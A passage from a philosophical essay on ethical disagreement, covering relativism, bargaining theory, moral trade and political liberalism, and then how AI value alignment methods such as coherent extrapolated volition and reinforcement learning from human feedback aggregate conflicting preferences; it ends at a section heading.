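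Velleman uses an analogy with directions to explain why customs give people reasons. "Washington Square is straight ahead" tells a pedestrian where to go only because it is said from her position. "Washington Square is straight ahead of someone walking south on Fifth Avenue" helps her only if she knows that she is that person. Similarly, when a member of a community says "this is wrong", it means "wrong for us" and guides the community's members. An anthropologist who reports that the practice is wrong for the Mbuti states the same fact without telling anyone what to do.

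Velleman traces the force of these reasons to a drive to live with other people and to make sense of one another. People must interpret each other quickly, so they need shared expectations about what makes someone angry, what is a joke and whom to admire. In Greenwich Village, where people ordinarily admire scholars, the fact that someone is a widely cited scholar is a reason to admire her, but it might not be in another community. He thinks that asking whose reasons are the real ones, apart from any perspective, is like asking for the correct directions to Washington Square without giving a starting point.

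Velleman thinks the customs a community can settle on are limited, because human beings everywhere dislike pain and separation and want company. If a norm held in every community, as the incest taboo may, he would call it ubiquitous rather than universal, because its authority in each community would come from that community's own perspective. Curry's finding that societies approve of the same kinds of cooperation is therefore compatible with relativism, since it shows that certain norms are widespread but not what gives them their authority.

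### Have they stopped disagreeing?

The standard objection to relativism is that it explains away real disagreement. If a Kikuyu says "permissible for us" and an Mbuti says "wrong for us", they don't contradict each other, just as two people don't when one says "I'm hungry" and the other says "I'm not". Yet the Kikuyu and the Mbuti seem to be arguing about something. Some relativists try to account for this with faultless disagreement, in which one person accepts a claim that another rejects and neither is mistaken. Velleman thinks this is impossible.

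Instead, he accepts that they do not disagree about any claim and says that they have a practical disagreement over how to treat young women. The philosopher Charles Stevenson had earlier described something similar as disagreement in attitude. In a passage that Hauptli quotes, James Rachels says that people who agree on all the facts about gun control may still want things that cannot both happen. They have plenty to argue about, because each is trying to change what the other does.

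Velleman goes further than Stevenson and suggests that distant communities may not share enough concepts to disagree directly. Actions depend on descriptions that people learn from their society, so members of one community may choose between options that another has never imagined. This is plausible for some rituals, but less so when both sides understand a practice well enough to campaign for or against it.

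The reply about practical disagreement explains why people argue, but not everything they seem to be arguing about. A Kikuyu woman may wonder whether her community is right to practise circumcision, and she does not seem to be asking what its customs are. Velleman can say that she may find reasons to abolish the practice in other Kikuyu values, such as care for daughters, but he cannot guarantee it, and he says that outsiders should not assume it. He also holds that a dissenter's justification fails unless it eventually leads back to attitudes that people around her ordinarily have. A critic will reply that some reformers were right before anyone else shared the attitudes that supported their views.

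Velleman's account is also less helpful to the heirs than it first appears, because Ana, Ben and Cora belong to one family and probably share most of their customs. If their community usually honours the dead with a gravestone and regards a shrine as excessive, Cora's justification may fail. To count both Ana and Cora as right, Velleman would have to find reasons for both a farm and a shrine in their shared way of life, or show that they no longer share one.

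## What can agents agree on if they share no ethics?

Even if the heirs no longer share a way of life, they share a piece of land, and they may be able to agree on what happens to it without agreeing on what ought to happen. Similarly, a buyer and a seller can agree on a price for a house without agreeing on what it is worth.

### Bargaining without a common scale

In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), the mathematician John Nash described a negotiation by the outcomes the parties could agree on (including lotteries), their utilities for those outcomes, and the fallback, what each party gets if they reach no agreement. Kıbrıs (2008) points out in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* that an agreement needs everyone's consent, so any one party can bring about the fallback by refusing.

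Nash asked how much two rational and equally skilled bargainers should expect to gain. He required the answer to meet four conditions:

1. No other available outcome would be better for both.
2. If the situation is the same for both, they gain equally.
3. Changing the units of either person's utilities does not change the outcome.
4. If they would choose an outcome from a wide range of options, they would still choose it after some of the other options disappeared.

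He proved that only one rule meets all four. It multiplies the parties' gains over the fallback and chooses the outcome with the largest product. If Cora's units triple, every product triples, so the rule still chooses the same outcome. When the aggregator added utilities, tripling Cora's units gave her the land.

The proof uses units in which the outcome with the largest product gives each person a gain of 1. No available outcome can then have gains that add up to more than 2, because a lottery between the two outcomes, with a small enough chance of the one with the higher sum, would have a product above 1. All the real options therefore belong to a larger set that is symmetrical between the two people and in which gains never add up to more than 2. The first two conditions select a gain of 1 each from this larger set, and by the fourth condition the parties would choose the same outcome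 from the real options. By the third condition, the choice of units doesn't affect the result.

The fourth condition is the controversial one. Suppose Ana and Ben are dividing £100, get nothing if they cannot agree, and value each extra pound equally. They will presumably take £50 each. If they then learn that Ben may not receive more than £50, Nash's rule still gives them £50 each. Ana could complain that Ben now gets the most he could hope for while she gets only half of her maximum. *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) proposes a rule that responds to this complaint by giving each person the same fraction of their largest possible gain. Ana would get about £67 and Ben about £33, two-thirds of each person's maximum.

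Their rule keeps Nash's first three conditions but replaces the fourth with monotonicity, which says that new options should not make a person worse off if they leave the best outcome the other could get unchanged. Rachmilevitch notes in *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions* that each rule is the only one that satisfies the three shared conditions and its own fourth. Anyone who finds both fourth conditions attractive therefore has to give up at least one of the five conditions.

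### Three lotteries for the land

Both rules extend to three people. Suppose that if the heirs fail to agree, the land will stay tied up in court, which each heir considers exactly as bad as their least favourite use, so the fallback is worth 0 to everyone. The table shows the lottery each rule recommends and the heirs' expected utilities, with an equal-chance draw for comparison.

| Rule | Farm | Wood | Shrine | Ana | Ben | Cora |
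|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 37% | 46% | 17% | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 23% | 43% | 35% | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Equal chances | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.50 |

Nash's rule gives the shrine a small chance because it is worth little to anyone but Cora, while the wood is Ben's first choice and worth more than half as much to Ana as her own first choice. Cora is in effect penalised for having unusual wishes. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule takes each heir 46 per cent of the way from the fallback to their first choice. This treats the heirs equally in one sense, but it does not mean that they are equally well off or equally satisfied.

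None of the three lotteries is better than another for every heir. Ana and Ben do best under Nash's rule and Cora does best with equal chances, so the heirs could disagree about which rule to use, much as they did about the land.

Both bargaining rules also give more to the party that minds risk less. Kıbrıs imagines the European Union negotiating with a candidate country over the country's tariff on European goods. The country wants a tariff of 1, the highest possible, and the Union wants 0. If neither side minds risk, both rules set the tariff at 0.5. If the country is cautious, so that its utility is the square root of the tariff, Nash's rule lowers the tariff to about 0.33 and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule to 0.38. This is plausible as a prediction, because a party that fears a breakdown will concede more to avoid one. It is harder to defend as a recommendation to an arbitrator, since people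 are often cautious because they are poor.

### Power and the fallback

The heirs' results also depend on what happens if they do not agree. Suppose a neighbour would let Cora keep a small shrine on his land while the dispute lasted, and this would be worth 0.3 to her. Without an agreement, Ana and Ben would get the same as before. Nash's rule now gives the shrine option a 42 per cent chance instead of 17. Cora's expected utility rises from 0.36 to 0.56, while Ana's falls to 0.45 and Ben's to 0.34, although nobody's preferences about the land have changed.

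If the fallback is the shrine itself, perhaps because their father's will says so, every alternative is worse for Cora, so she refuses them all and the shrine stays. Nash considered only situations in which both parties could gain, so his theory does not apply here, and Ana and Ben cannot use it to argue that Cora ought to give way.

People can also improve their position by making the fallback worse for others. Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) extended his theory to situations involving threats. If Ben could credibly threaten to poison the soil, the others might accept a larger chance of the wood to stop him. So a bargaining solution that needs no common scale of utility can still reflect who has the most power to hurt the others.

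### Gauthier's morality for bargainers

The philosopher David Gauthier thought that rational bargaining could still produce a morality. In *Morals by agreement* (1986), he started from people who each try to satisfy their own preferences and argued that they would accept impartial constraints, because everyone can end up worse off when each person pursues her own interest directly.

Gauthier first had to say what such people would agree to. His rule measures each person's concession as a fraction of the most she could have gained, and makes the largest fraction as small as possible. *The Maximum Claims of Gauthier's Bargainers* (2010) explains that, under certain assumptions, this amounts to giving everyone the same relative advantage. For the heirs, the rule selects the Kalai-Smorodinsky lottery, in which each concedes 54 per cent.

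Gauthier also had to explain why anyone would keep an agreement when she could gain by cheating. His answer was that people can often tell who is trustworthy and will cooperate only with those who are. With the payoffs from the parents' dilemma, two people who recognise each other as reliable get 15 each, while two known cheats get 10 each. This is a good reason to be reliable among perceptive people, but a weaker one for a talented liar, who might get 25 by cheating.

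The fallback posed a different problem because, as Lehning observes in *Right Constraints?*, unfairness in the initial position is likely to pass through the bargaining to the result. Gauthier therefore rejected the economist James Buchanan's proposal to start from what people would have without cooperation, which may include the proceeds of robbery. He also rejected Harsanyi's proposal to start from what they would get if they carried out their threats. Under Gauthier's "proviso", nobody may bring into the bargaining what she gained by making others worse off, so Ben would gain nothing by threatening to poison the soil.

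Gauthier defended the proviso with a story in which a master proposes that the slaves go free and continue to serve voluntarily. Everyone seems to gain, because the masters no longer pay for guards and the slaves escape the whip. But once the slaves are free they have no reason to keep serving, since they agreed only because of a threat that no longer exists. Gauthier concluded that rational people will keep agreements only if the starting point was free of coercion.

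The story does show that coerced agreements are fragile, but if the masters kept the whips within reach, the slaves would still have a reason to comply. Critics usually object that if Gauthier condemns that arrangement too, he relies on a moral objection to coercion that he was supposed to derive from self-interest. Applying the proviso also requires a view about who owns what. If Cora occupies the land because her father promised it to her, she may say that she is only taking what is hers and that Ana wants to profit at her expense.

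Hardin (2009), in *Bargaining for Justice*, adds that Gauthier has only a partial theory of distributive justice, because it covers only what people gain from working together. Those who have nothing to contribute get no share. Gauthier accepted that a morality of mutual advantage would not protect animals or people with the most severe disabilities. Many readers have taken this as a reason to reject his theory.

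### Trading one conviction for another

People who disagree about ethics can sometimes each do better by their own standards if they bargain over a wider range of things. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) imagines Victoria, a vegetarian who wants to reduce animal suffering, and her friend Paul, who gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty. Paul thinks animals do not matter morally, but he doesn't much mind what he eats. He agrees to become a vegetarian if Victoria gives 1 per cent of her income to the poor. She thinks the arrangement roughly doubles the good she does for animals, and he thinks a small inconvenience is well worth several hundred dollars a year for people in poverty.

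Neither friend has to accept the other's values, and nobody has to decide whether the animals gained more than the poor. Each friend only compares the deal with what would have happened without it. Ord doubts there is any sensible way to add such gains together, since each is a gain according to a different moral view.

Even direct opponents can trade. In another of his examples, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. Both would rather have the $2,000 go to Oxfam than have their donations cancel out, so they can agree to donate it there instead. This can work even if each believes their own side spends money twice as effectively. Each then thinks the two original donations have the same net effect as giving $500 to their own cause, so both should accept if they think a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as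 much good as a dollar to that cause.

Many people say they would accept such a deal. In a draft paper, *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, Pelc (2025) asked 2,244 Americans to imagine redirecting $100 from a political cause to a charity if an opponent did the same. About 86 per cent agreed when the causes were the Democratic and Republican parties, and 73 per cent when they were the two sides of the abortion debate. In a second survey, in the last days of the 2024 presidential campaign, 88 per cent of moderate partisans and 78 per cent of strong ones agreed. No money changed hands, so these figures probably overstate how many people would trade. Respondents in the first survey who had just read about vote trading in Congress were less willing, which suggests some of the support was shallow.

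The most common worry was that the other person would not keep the bargain, and a quarter of the first sample chose it as their main one. Ord thinks that receipts, deposits and repeated dealings can help with this, but that it is harder to know what the other person would have done without the bargain. Paul might have been about to give up meat, in which case Victoria paid for a change he would have made anyway. Someone who saw a market for vegetarianism might start eating meat so that others would pay him to stop, which is a small version of Ben's threat to the soil.

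Moral trade also requires that one side can give something up without much sacrifice. If Cora cares about honouring the dead in general, Ana might get the farm by offering to tend the family's graves for the rest of her life. But if Cora believes that the dead are owed this particular land, she may regard the offer as a bribe. Pelc points out that polarisation makes such trades harder, because as more issues line up with party loyalty, there are fewer on which one of the opponents is indifferent.

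### Consensus or truce

Societies face the same problem with millions of members who cannot walk away. John Rawls argued in *Political Liberalism* (1993) that free people who reason well will go on disagreeing about religion and the good life, partly because the evidence is complex and their experiences differ. He still hoped for an "overlapping consensus" on principles of justice for their shared institutions. Each citizen would support those principles for moral reasons drawn from her own wider view. A Christian might support religious freedom because she believes forced faith is worthless, while a follower of Kant might support it because it respects people's autonomy.

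Rawls contrasted an overlapping consensus with a modus vivendi, a truce that each side keeps only while it cannot do better. In the sixteenth century, Catholics and Protestants both thought that a ruler should uphold the true religion and suppress heresy. If they tolerated each other only because neither could win, toleration would end when one side became strong enough. An overlapping consensus is supposed to survive a shift in power, so it should not depend on what either side could get without an agreement.

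In a footnote, Ord applies Rawls's term "modus vivendi" to an alliance between a utilitarian and a Hindu who promote vegetarianism for different reasons. The term seems too harsh, because both have moral reasons that would remain if one of them gained power. Their agreement on this single issue looks more like a small overlapping consensus.

Rawls's proposal has two limits. First, he sought agreement only among "reasonable" citizens, who are willing to offer others fair terms and who accept that sincere people will disagree. That is a substantial ethical commitment, and someone who thinks heresy endangers souls may reject it. Second, citizens who share political values may rank them differently. In a footnote on abortion, Rawls listed respect for human life, the continuation of society over time and the equality of women, and wrote that any reasonable balance of these would give women a qualified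 right to abortion in the first trimester. He later said that this was an opinion, not an argument.

The political philosopher John Gray thought it was a mistake to seek consensus. In *Two Faces of Liberalism* (2000), he built on Berlin's pluralism to argue that there are many good ways of life, that some cannot be combined, and that no political system is best for all of them. He recommended a modus vivendi as an aim in its own right, meaning that people with conflicting values should look for institutions that let them live together. Different societies may reasonably find different ones. Gray held that almost every way of life needs some peace, though peace does not outrank every other value.

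A utilitarian can reach a similar position without giving up his own ethics. In *CEV*, Tomasik argues that some human values are irreconcilably opposed to his aim of reducing suffering, and says he does not want an AI to act on them. He later became more sympathetic to compromise, because cooperation means "not getting everything you want in order to avoid getting nothing at all".

This attitude makes sense for someone who would otherwise get nothing. A majority that can easily impose its way of life has much less reason to compromise, and a truce may leave a minority with very little. Gray tried to limit this by denying legitimacy to governments that practise or permit evils such as genocide and torture, which he thought make any good life impossible. The limit is hard to object to, but like Gauthier's proviso, it is an ethical restriction on how people may use their power, and it does not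 follow from the truce.

### Hearing the other side

Stuart Hampshire asked for less agreement than Rawls did. In *Justice Is Conflict* (1999), he rejected Plato's picture of justice as harmony, both in a city and within a person's mind. People's ideas of the good come from different histories and imaginations, and he expected them always to conflict. But people can share a principle of procedure, which lawyers call *audi alteram partem* ("hear the other side").

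Hampshire thought the principle of hearing both sides did not come from any particular ethics. Every society has councils, courts or assemblies where people argue before a decision. Individuals learn to deliberate by copying these public arguments in their own heads, weighing the reasons for and against an action. So even a person who despises her opponents' values knows what it is to hear both sides. The details of a fair procedure vary from place to place, and Hampshire accepted that custom determines most of them.

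Hampshire's argument is weakest where it moves from weighing considerations to listening to people. A persecutor can carefully weigh both sides of whether burning a heretic will save souls without believing that the heretic is entitled to reply. Korsgaard's argument from agency has a similar gap, because Caligula could value his own power of choice without valuing anyone else's. Hampshire gives a good account of what people owe each other when they already want to settle a conflict by argument, but he has less to offer against someone who would rather win by force.

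Before holding a hearing, agents must also decide who should be heard. Cora might say that the dead are a party to the land dispute and need someone to speak for them. Ana would reply that there is nobody to represent. The same question arises about animals, future generations and, in the abortion debate, fetuses. People who disagree about whose interests matter will disagree about whether a procedure heard every side, so the procedure cannot neutrally settle whose interests matter.

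### Agreeing on how to decide

People who disagree about ends might still agree on a procedure for deciding, but the heirs' three lotteries show how they can disagree about the procedure too. If the heirs vote on which lottery to use, Ana and Ben choose Nash's rule and Cora loses by two to one. She could reasonably ask who decided that they should vote. If they bargain about it instead, they make no progress, because a lottery over the three lotteries is just another lottery over the farm, the wood and the shrine. They would be back in the original negotiation, with the same options and the same fallback.

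But the heirs can settle without agreeing on the best procedure. Going to court is worth 0 to each of them, and any of the three lotteries is worth more, so they all have a reason to accept any of the lotteries rather than continue the dispute. If one lottery is already customary in their family, or a mediator proposes it first, holding out for a better one may not be worth the risk. Many real procedures keep people's support in this way. Few citizens think their country's voting system is the fairest possible, but most would rather keep it than fight over a replacement.

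Agreement also comes more easily when a procedure will govern many decisions. Someone who loses a vote on taxes may win the next one on schools, so she can judge the system by what she expects from it over a lifetime. People who choose a rule before they know whom it will favor, as Taurek's six patients did, may even all prefer the same one. The heirs have only one piece of land and already know what they want, so Cora cannot expect to get her way in a later decision.

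Some people will refuse even then. Cora's utilities rest on the assumption that she will accept gambles, but she may come to think that nobody should draw lots over what the dead are owed. Someone who considers abortion murder may obey a law that permits it and still deny that a fair vote made it right.

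## What follows for building one value function into an AI system?

Cora can refuse to draw lots, but a program managing the land for all three heirs would have to do something with it, even if that meant leaving it alone. Designers of AI systems face this problem whenever one system acts for people who want different things. They can give the system their own values or try to derive its values from other people's preferences.

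### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known plan for deriving an AI's values from people is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004). Eliezer Yudkowsky, of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wanted a goal for an AI powerful enough to control humanity's future. He rejected any fixed list of moral principles because the programmers might get one wrong and leave no way to correct it. If members of al-Qaeda were writing such an AI, he would want them to distrust their present moral views, so he thought he should distrust his own.

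His alternative starts from what people would want under better conditions. If Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, his "volition", in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B. The AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had "grown up farther together". If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it, his volition does not include the killing. The condition of growing up together means that the AI would model people talking to and influencing one another, because Yudkowsky thought people often become kinder in company.

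This resembles the idealisation in ideal-advisor theories, but Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to track how far it could trust the result, and he proposed three measures for this. Spread is how unpredictable a volition is. Muddle is how far the volition contradicts itself, as when Fred would refuse a banana if he had one and complain if he didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person as he is now.

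Yudkowsky calls a wish coherent when many people's volitions strongly agree on it, with little spread or muddle, and no strong disagreement opposes it. A strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a slight, muddled one held by 60 per cent, so coherence is not the same as majority support. He also wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, if our distant future selves would probably treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, the AI should not fill our lives with cheesecake, but it should perhaps stop us destroying the cheesecakes we have.

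Where wishes conflict, the AI is not supposed to invent an agreement. It may extrapolate further, or try a second way of ordering the steps, to see whether the conflict disappears. If the conflict remains, the AI should accept that humanity wants nothing coherent on the matter, and if this is true of everything, the project should shut down safely. The heirs' volitions might cohere only in opposing the quarry. The plan does not assume that every ethical question has an answer people would agree on, so the sceptical argument does not refute the plan.

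The difficulties arise when people neither fully agree nor deadlock. The AI needs a rate for comparing a strong preference of the few with a slight preference of the many, and Yudkowsky does not supply one. Leaving a question open also favours whoever likes things as they are. If people's volitions do not cohere on abortion and the AI does nothing, each country keeps its present law, which either one side regards as permitting murder or the other regards as an assault on women's freedom.

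Yudkowsky saw a different danger in his plan. The AI's first task would be to ask humanity what should replace it, and he came to think that a sufficiently large majority should be able to rewrite even the rules about coherence, because otherwise the programmers' first attempt would be too hard to change. But if 80 per cent of people turned out to be selfish on reflection, they might vote to exclude the other 20 per cent. He declined to prevent this with a built-in bill of rights, saying that if he wrote down ten rights he would get at least three wrong. His safeguard was a "Last Judge", who could see the predicted outcome and switch the AI off but not change its plans.

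### Is there anything definite to extrapolate?

An AI can extrapolate Fred's values only if it can separate them from his mistakes. In *Only humans can have human values*, Phil Goetz argues that nobody can do this in general. He describes a psychology class that looked interested whenever the professor walked to the left of the room and bored whenever he walked to the right. By the end of the semester, the professor was lecturing entirely from the left corner and hadn't noticed the change. Goetz asks whether the professor had a bias towards the left or a preference for attentive students, and thinks there is no right answer.

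Our intuitions about which impulses count as values do not follow a consistent rule. Evolution gave people a desire for sex because it leads to children, yet most of us do not think a couple using contraception have misunderstood what they want. By the same reasoning, a taste for sugar is a genuine value even where sugar is bad for us, and so is the pleasure some men take in violence, but many people would rather call these obsolete instincts. Goetz concludes that a person's values depend on beliefs, habits of thought and surroundings together, and that these can settle into many stable combinations, such as a Catholic one or a tolerant cosmopolitan one. The line between values and errors seems obvious to people within any of these combinations.

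Yudkowsky would let people decide which of their desires should count. That removes some of the ambiguity, but the judgement comes from the same network as the desires, so a Catholic and a cosmopolitan may each approve the extrapolation that confirms their outlook. Carlsmith's worry about the order in which Cora reads her books leads to a similar conclusion.

However, Goetz goes too far when he infers that only more humans could carry on human values. One reader of his essay replied that an AI does not have to like sugar or violence itself, because it can care about what people experience. An AI that serves living people can also keep asking them what they want as their circumstances change. Goetz accepts that we know something about how human values extend to new situations, though less as those situations become stranger. His objection is therefore strongest against extrapolating human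 values once to settle the distant future.

Tomasik objects that the choice of minds is arbitrary too. Yudkowsky's plan includes living humans, but someone could add animals, the dead, or people who might have been born. Tomasik also doubts that reflection would remove every conflict, since non-religious people who have thought long and hard about abortion still disagree about whether to oppose it. When he later came to support compromise, he suggested that democracy and intellectual discussion could help approximate Yudkowsky's plan.

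A reader who replied to Tomasik thought reflection and compromise could make such conflicts smaller. With a little more wisdom, people might stop wanting to see sinful children burn, and if they didn't, the children's wish not to burn would outweigh theirs. An AI might also make abortion rare by arranging things so that most pregnancies were wanted, although the two sides would still disagree about it. This suggestion seems the most useful because it does not require anyone to change their values. But another reader pointed out that the first reader had assumed that choice outweighs the value others place on the fetus's life, and had left the fetus out of the calculation.

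### Three choices that come first

*Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) explains why the AI cannot make such choices for its designers. Before any system can draw its ethics from a group, somebody has to decide whose views count (standing), how to measure them (measurement), and how to combine them (aggregation). A group can vote on who belongs to it, but somebody has to decide who takes part in that vote. Women in the United States gained the vote because men, who already had it, voted to give it to them.

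A self-driving car shows how much standing, or whose preferences count, matters. According to a study that Baum cites, how a car's software drives can change its energy use per mile by 13 per cent. A car that learns from its passengers will tend to hurry, because the preferences of people who breathe the exhaust and future generations affected by climate change aren't counted. Counting future people might reverse the result, since they could vastly outnumber everyone alive. Counting AI systems might also reverse it, since someone could copy them until they outvoted everyone else.

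How an AI system measures values matters even for one person. An environmentalist may drive fast but sincerely say that people ought to drive slowly, so a car would learn opposite preferences from her driving and her stated views. In a review of 41 studies of how much people discount the future, the estimated annual rates ran from minus 6 per cent, at which later benefits matter more than present ones, to infinity, at which later benefits do not matter at all. Much of the difference came from how the researchers measured the rate. Idealising people's views would not necessarily help. Baum mentions the philosopher David Benatar, whose careful reasoning led him to conclude that it is wrong to have children, presumably not the view he started with.

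The third choice raises the problems of voting cycles and interpersonal comparison that the heirs face. Baum adds that many people hold "protected" values, which they refuse to trade for anything. If one person thinks nobody may pollute beyond a limit and another thinks nobody may restrict how he drives, an AI that measured the strength of their views might find both infinitely strong. It could cap the strength of every view, but this would misrepresent both people.

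Baum concludes that designers who derive an AI's ethics from society must still make ethical decisions, and that these decisions can matter more than whether they consult society at all. The first point is hard to dispute, and Yudkowsky had already accepted it, writing that handing the decision to humanity "is still a decision". Whether the second is true depends on the case. A designer who lets a billion people vote by a debatable rule imposes less on them than one who builds in his own view of abortion, and people who dislike the rule can at least see that it was not chosen to defeat them.

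### Leaving the ranking incomplete

In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Peter Eckersley argues that a system making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have a complete ranking of outcomes. He thought Arrow's theorem might not apply to AI systems, because the theorem excludes comparisons between people. He was more troubled by results in population ethics, the study of how to rank outcomes with different numbers of people.

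The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved several theorems showing that attractive principles can together rank possible populations in a circle. One principle is that some very happy population is at least as good as any population, however large, whose members have lives barely worth living. Other principles, about equality and about adding people whose lives are good, lead step by step to the conclusion that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better. The way a hospital system divides money between fertility treatment and extending lives implies an answer to such questions, even if nobody wrote one into the system.

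A system that learns its objective from human judgements faces the same problem, since any complete ranking it learns must break one of the principles. Designers could choose which principle to give up, but Eckersley thinks this would be irresponsible while informed people disagree about the choice. He proposes instead that the system treat some comparisons as uncertain.

He proves that leaving one gap in the ranking is never enough. In the heirs' circular vote, suppose the aggregator drops only the verdict that the shrine beats the farm. The farm still beats the wood and the wood beats the shrine, so transitivity puts the farm above the shrine and the pair is not left uncertain. She has to drop at least two of the three verdicts. The proof does not determine which two, so people who agree to leave gaps in a ranking may still disagree about where to put them.

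A system can also express its uncertainty as a probability, such as a 70 per cent chance that one outcome is better than another. Either way, it sometimes has to act without knowing which option is best. Eckersley suggests that it could do nothing, ask a person, choose at random, look for a clearly better option, treat the uncertain options as equally good, or do more research, though he admits that none of these is ideal. Looking for a clearly better option is the most attractive, when there is one. But if two patients need the last bed in intensive care tonight, doing nothing leaves both without it, and asking a doctor means choosing by that doctor's ethics. Incomplete rankings seem most valuable when a system can wait, because they prevent it from acting confidently on a comparison that nobody has justified.

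### Training on pooled feedback

In practice, chatbot developers have relied on a much simpler method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People see two replies to the same question and pick the one they prefer. Developers train a "reward model" to give each reply a score that predicts these choices, then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring replies. They also use written principles and automated graders, so human comparisons are only one influence on the result.

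The usual reward model assumes that all comparisons reflect a single scale of quality, with some random error. If two replies have scores *r*(x) and *r*(y), the predicted chance that someone picks x over y is e^*r*(x) / (e^*r*(x) + e^*r*(y)). But people's choices also differ because they want different things. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that a reward model trained without information about who made each choice ranks replies by Borda count, which here is the average share of comparisons each reply wins. The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair of replies is equally common.

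When the scores fit the data as well as possible, each reply's predicted number of wins equals the number of comparisons it won. Otherwise, a small change to its score would improve the fit. A reply with a higher score has a higher predicted chance of beating any given rival, so it must also have won more comparisons in total.

Their example is a college-advice chatbot whose customers come mostly from high-income families. Most of them prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, a US grant for poorer students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. Poorer students lose a great deal from this omission, for only a small gain to the majority.

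The method has another peculiarity, which appears when the numbers change. Suppose 60 per cent of students are rich and 40 per cent are poor, and the chatbot can reply with essay-writing tips, a clear guide to the grant or a vague guide to the grant. Rich students rank these replies in that order. Poor students rank the clear guide first, the vague guide second and the essay tips last.

The essay tips win 60 per cent of comparisons against each guide. Counting a reply against itself as half a win, as the proof does, their average is (0.6 + 0.6 + 0.5)/3, or 0.57. The clear guide wins only 40 per cent of comparisons with the essay tips, but it always beats the vague guide:

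| Reply | Average share won | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|
| Clear guide to the grant | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| Essay tips | 0.57 | 0 |
| Vague guide to the grant | 0.30 | −1.24 |

The clear guide therefore gets the highest score, although most students prefer the essay tips. From these scores, the model predicts that 58 per cent of students would choose the clear guide over the tips, but only 40 per cent would. Without the vague guide, the essay tips would score highest. Poor students do better here than in the original example, but only because someone happened to include an inferior version of the reply they wanted.

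If students gave each reply a numerical score instead, a standard regression would recover the average score. Siththaranjan and colleagues consider this a more natural way to combine preferences, and in the Pell Grant case it could give the poorer students' large losses their proper weight. But the average again requires interpersonal comparison, and students could gain by exaggerating their scores, just as voters can gain by misreporting rankings under a Borda count.

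### Averaging people's moral views

Designers could instead model each person separately and combine the models. In 2018 researchers proposed this for self-driving cars, using data from the Moral Machine website. They described each possible accident by features such as the number and age of the victims, represented each person's moral view as a list of weights on those features, and averaged the lists.

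Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, tested this idea on an imaginary population of two groups, each unanimous. They treated each group's list of weights as an arrow and found that the groups disagree about more cases as the angle between their arrows grows. The average arrow lies between the two, closer to the majority's than the groups' sizes would suggest.

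Under their formulas, a minority of 30 per cent that disagrees with the majority in half of all cases gets its way in about 26 per cent of the disputed ones. If the groups disagree in five out of six cases, the figure drops to about 13 per cent. Averaging therefore gives a minority the least influence when its views differ most from the majority's.

The minority does even worse if people misreport their views. Whatever the minority reports, the majority can exaggerate in the opposite direction until the average matches its own true view. Feffer and colleagues proved that the majority wins every dispute whenever the two groups reach a stable position, where neither could gain by changing its report. With a 30 per cent minority, such a position exists as long as the groups disagree about no more than roughly 86 per cent of cases.

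Taking the median weight on each feature would stop people from gaining by lying, but in this model the majority would win every dispute. Picking one person at random and following that person's views gives each group a chance of deciding in proportion to its size, and gives nobody a reason to lie. Economists have called this method unattractive because it leaves so much to luck and ignores everyone else. It resembles the heirs' equal-chance lottery, and people may accept it more readily for a piece of land than for a rule that governs every car in a country.

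Real groups are not unanimous, and few people could work out how to exaggerate their weights so precisely. Still, the model shows that averaging people's views is not a neutral compromise, even when the aggregator treats everyone alike.

### How much can comparisons miss?

In *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025), Paul Gölz, Nika Haghtalab and Kunhe Yang asked how badly training on comparisons can serve people on average. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any chatbot could achieve to the average utility the trained one achieves. A distortion of 5 means people could end up with only a fifth of the average utility they might have had.

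Comparisons provide some information about how strongly people feel, because someone with a slight preference will choose inconsistently. But they barely distinguish between preferences that are strong enough to make people choose almost consistently. Let *β* measure how closely people's choices follow their utilities. If *β* is 10, someone who gains half a unit from the better reply picks it 99.3 per cent of the time, and someone who gains a whole unit picks it 99.995 per cent of the time. Their choices look almost the same even though the second person's preference is twice as strong.

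Gölz and his co-authors proved that no method can guarantee a distortion much below half of *β* when *β* is large. Nash learning, which trains a chatbot whose replies win on average at least half of their comparisons with any rival's, guarantees about half of *β*. The usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback can have a distortion of at least about *β*, twice as high. Developers also normally penalise a chatbot for moving too far from its original behaviour, and the distortion can then grow exponentially with *β* or have no limit, depending on which replies people compare.

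These worst-case results show that the choice of training method affects whose preferences prevail, even with the same data, but they don't show how today's chatbots perform. For the heirs, Nash learning would give each of the three uses of the land an equal chance, because their majority vote is a symmetrical cycle. The usual reward model would give all three the same score. Distortion also depends on averaging different people's utilities, so a sceptic about interpersonal comparison could accept the proofs but deny that distortion measures anything important.

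Other work suggests that people's feedback may never record many of their differences. *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), by Lily Zhang, Smitha Milli and colleagues, surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and compared their preferences with the replies of 21 leading language models. The people's preferences varied much more than the models' replies. If a person chooses between two replies that express nearly the same outlook, her choice is weak evidence of which outlook she would prefer, and better aggregation cannot recover a preference she had no chance to express.

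### Several systems or personalised ones

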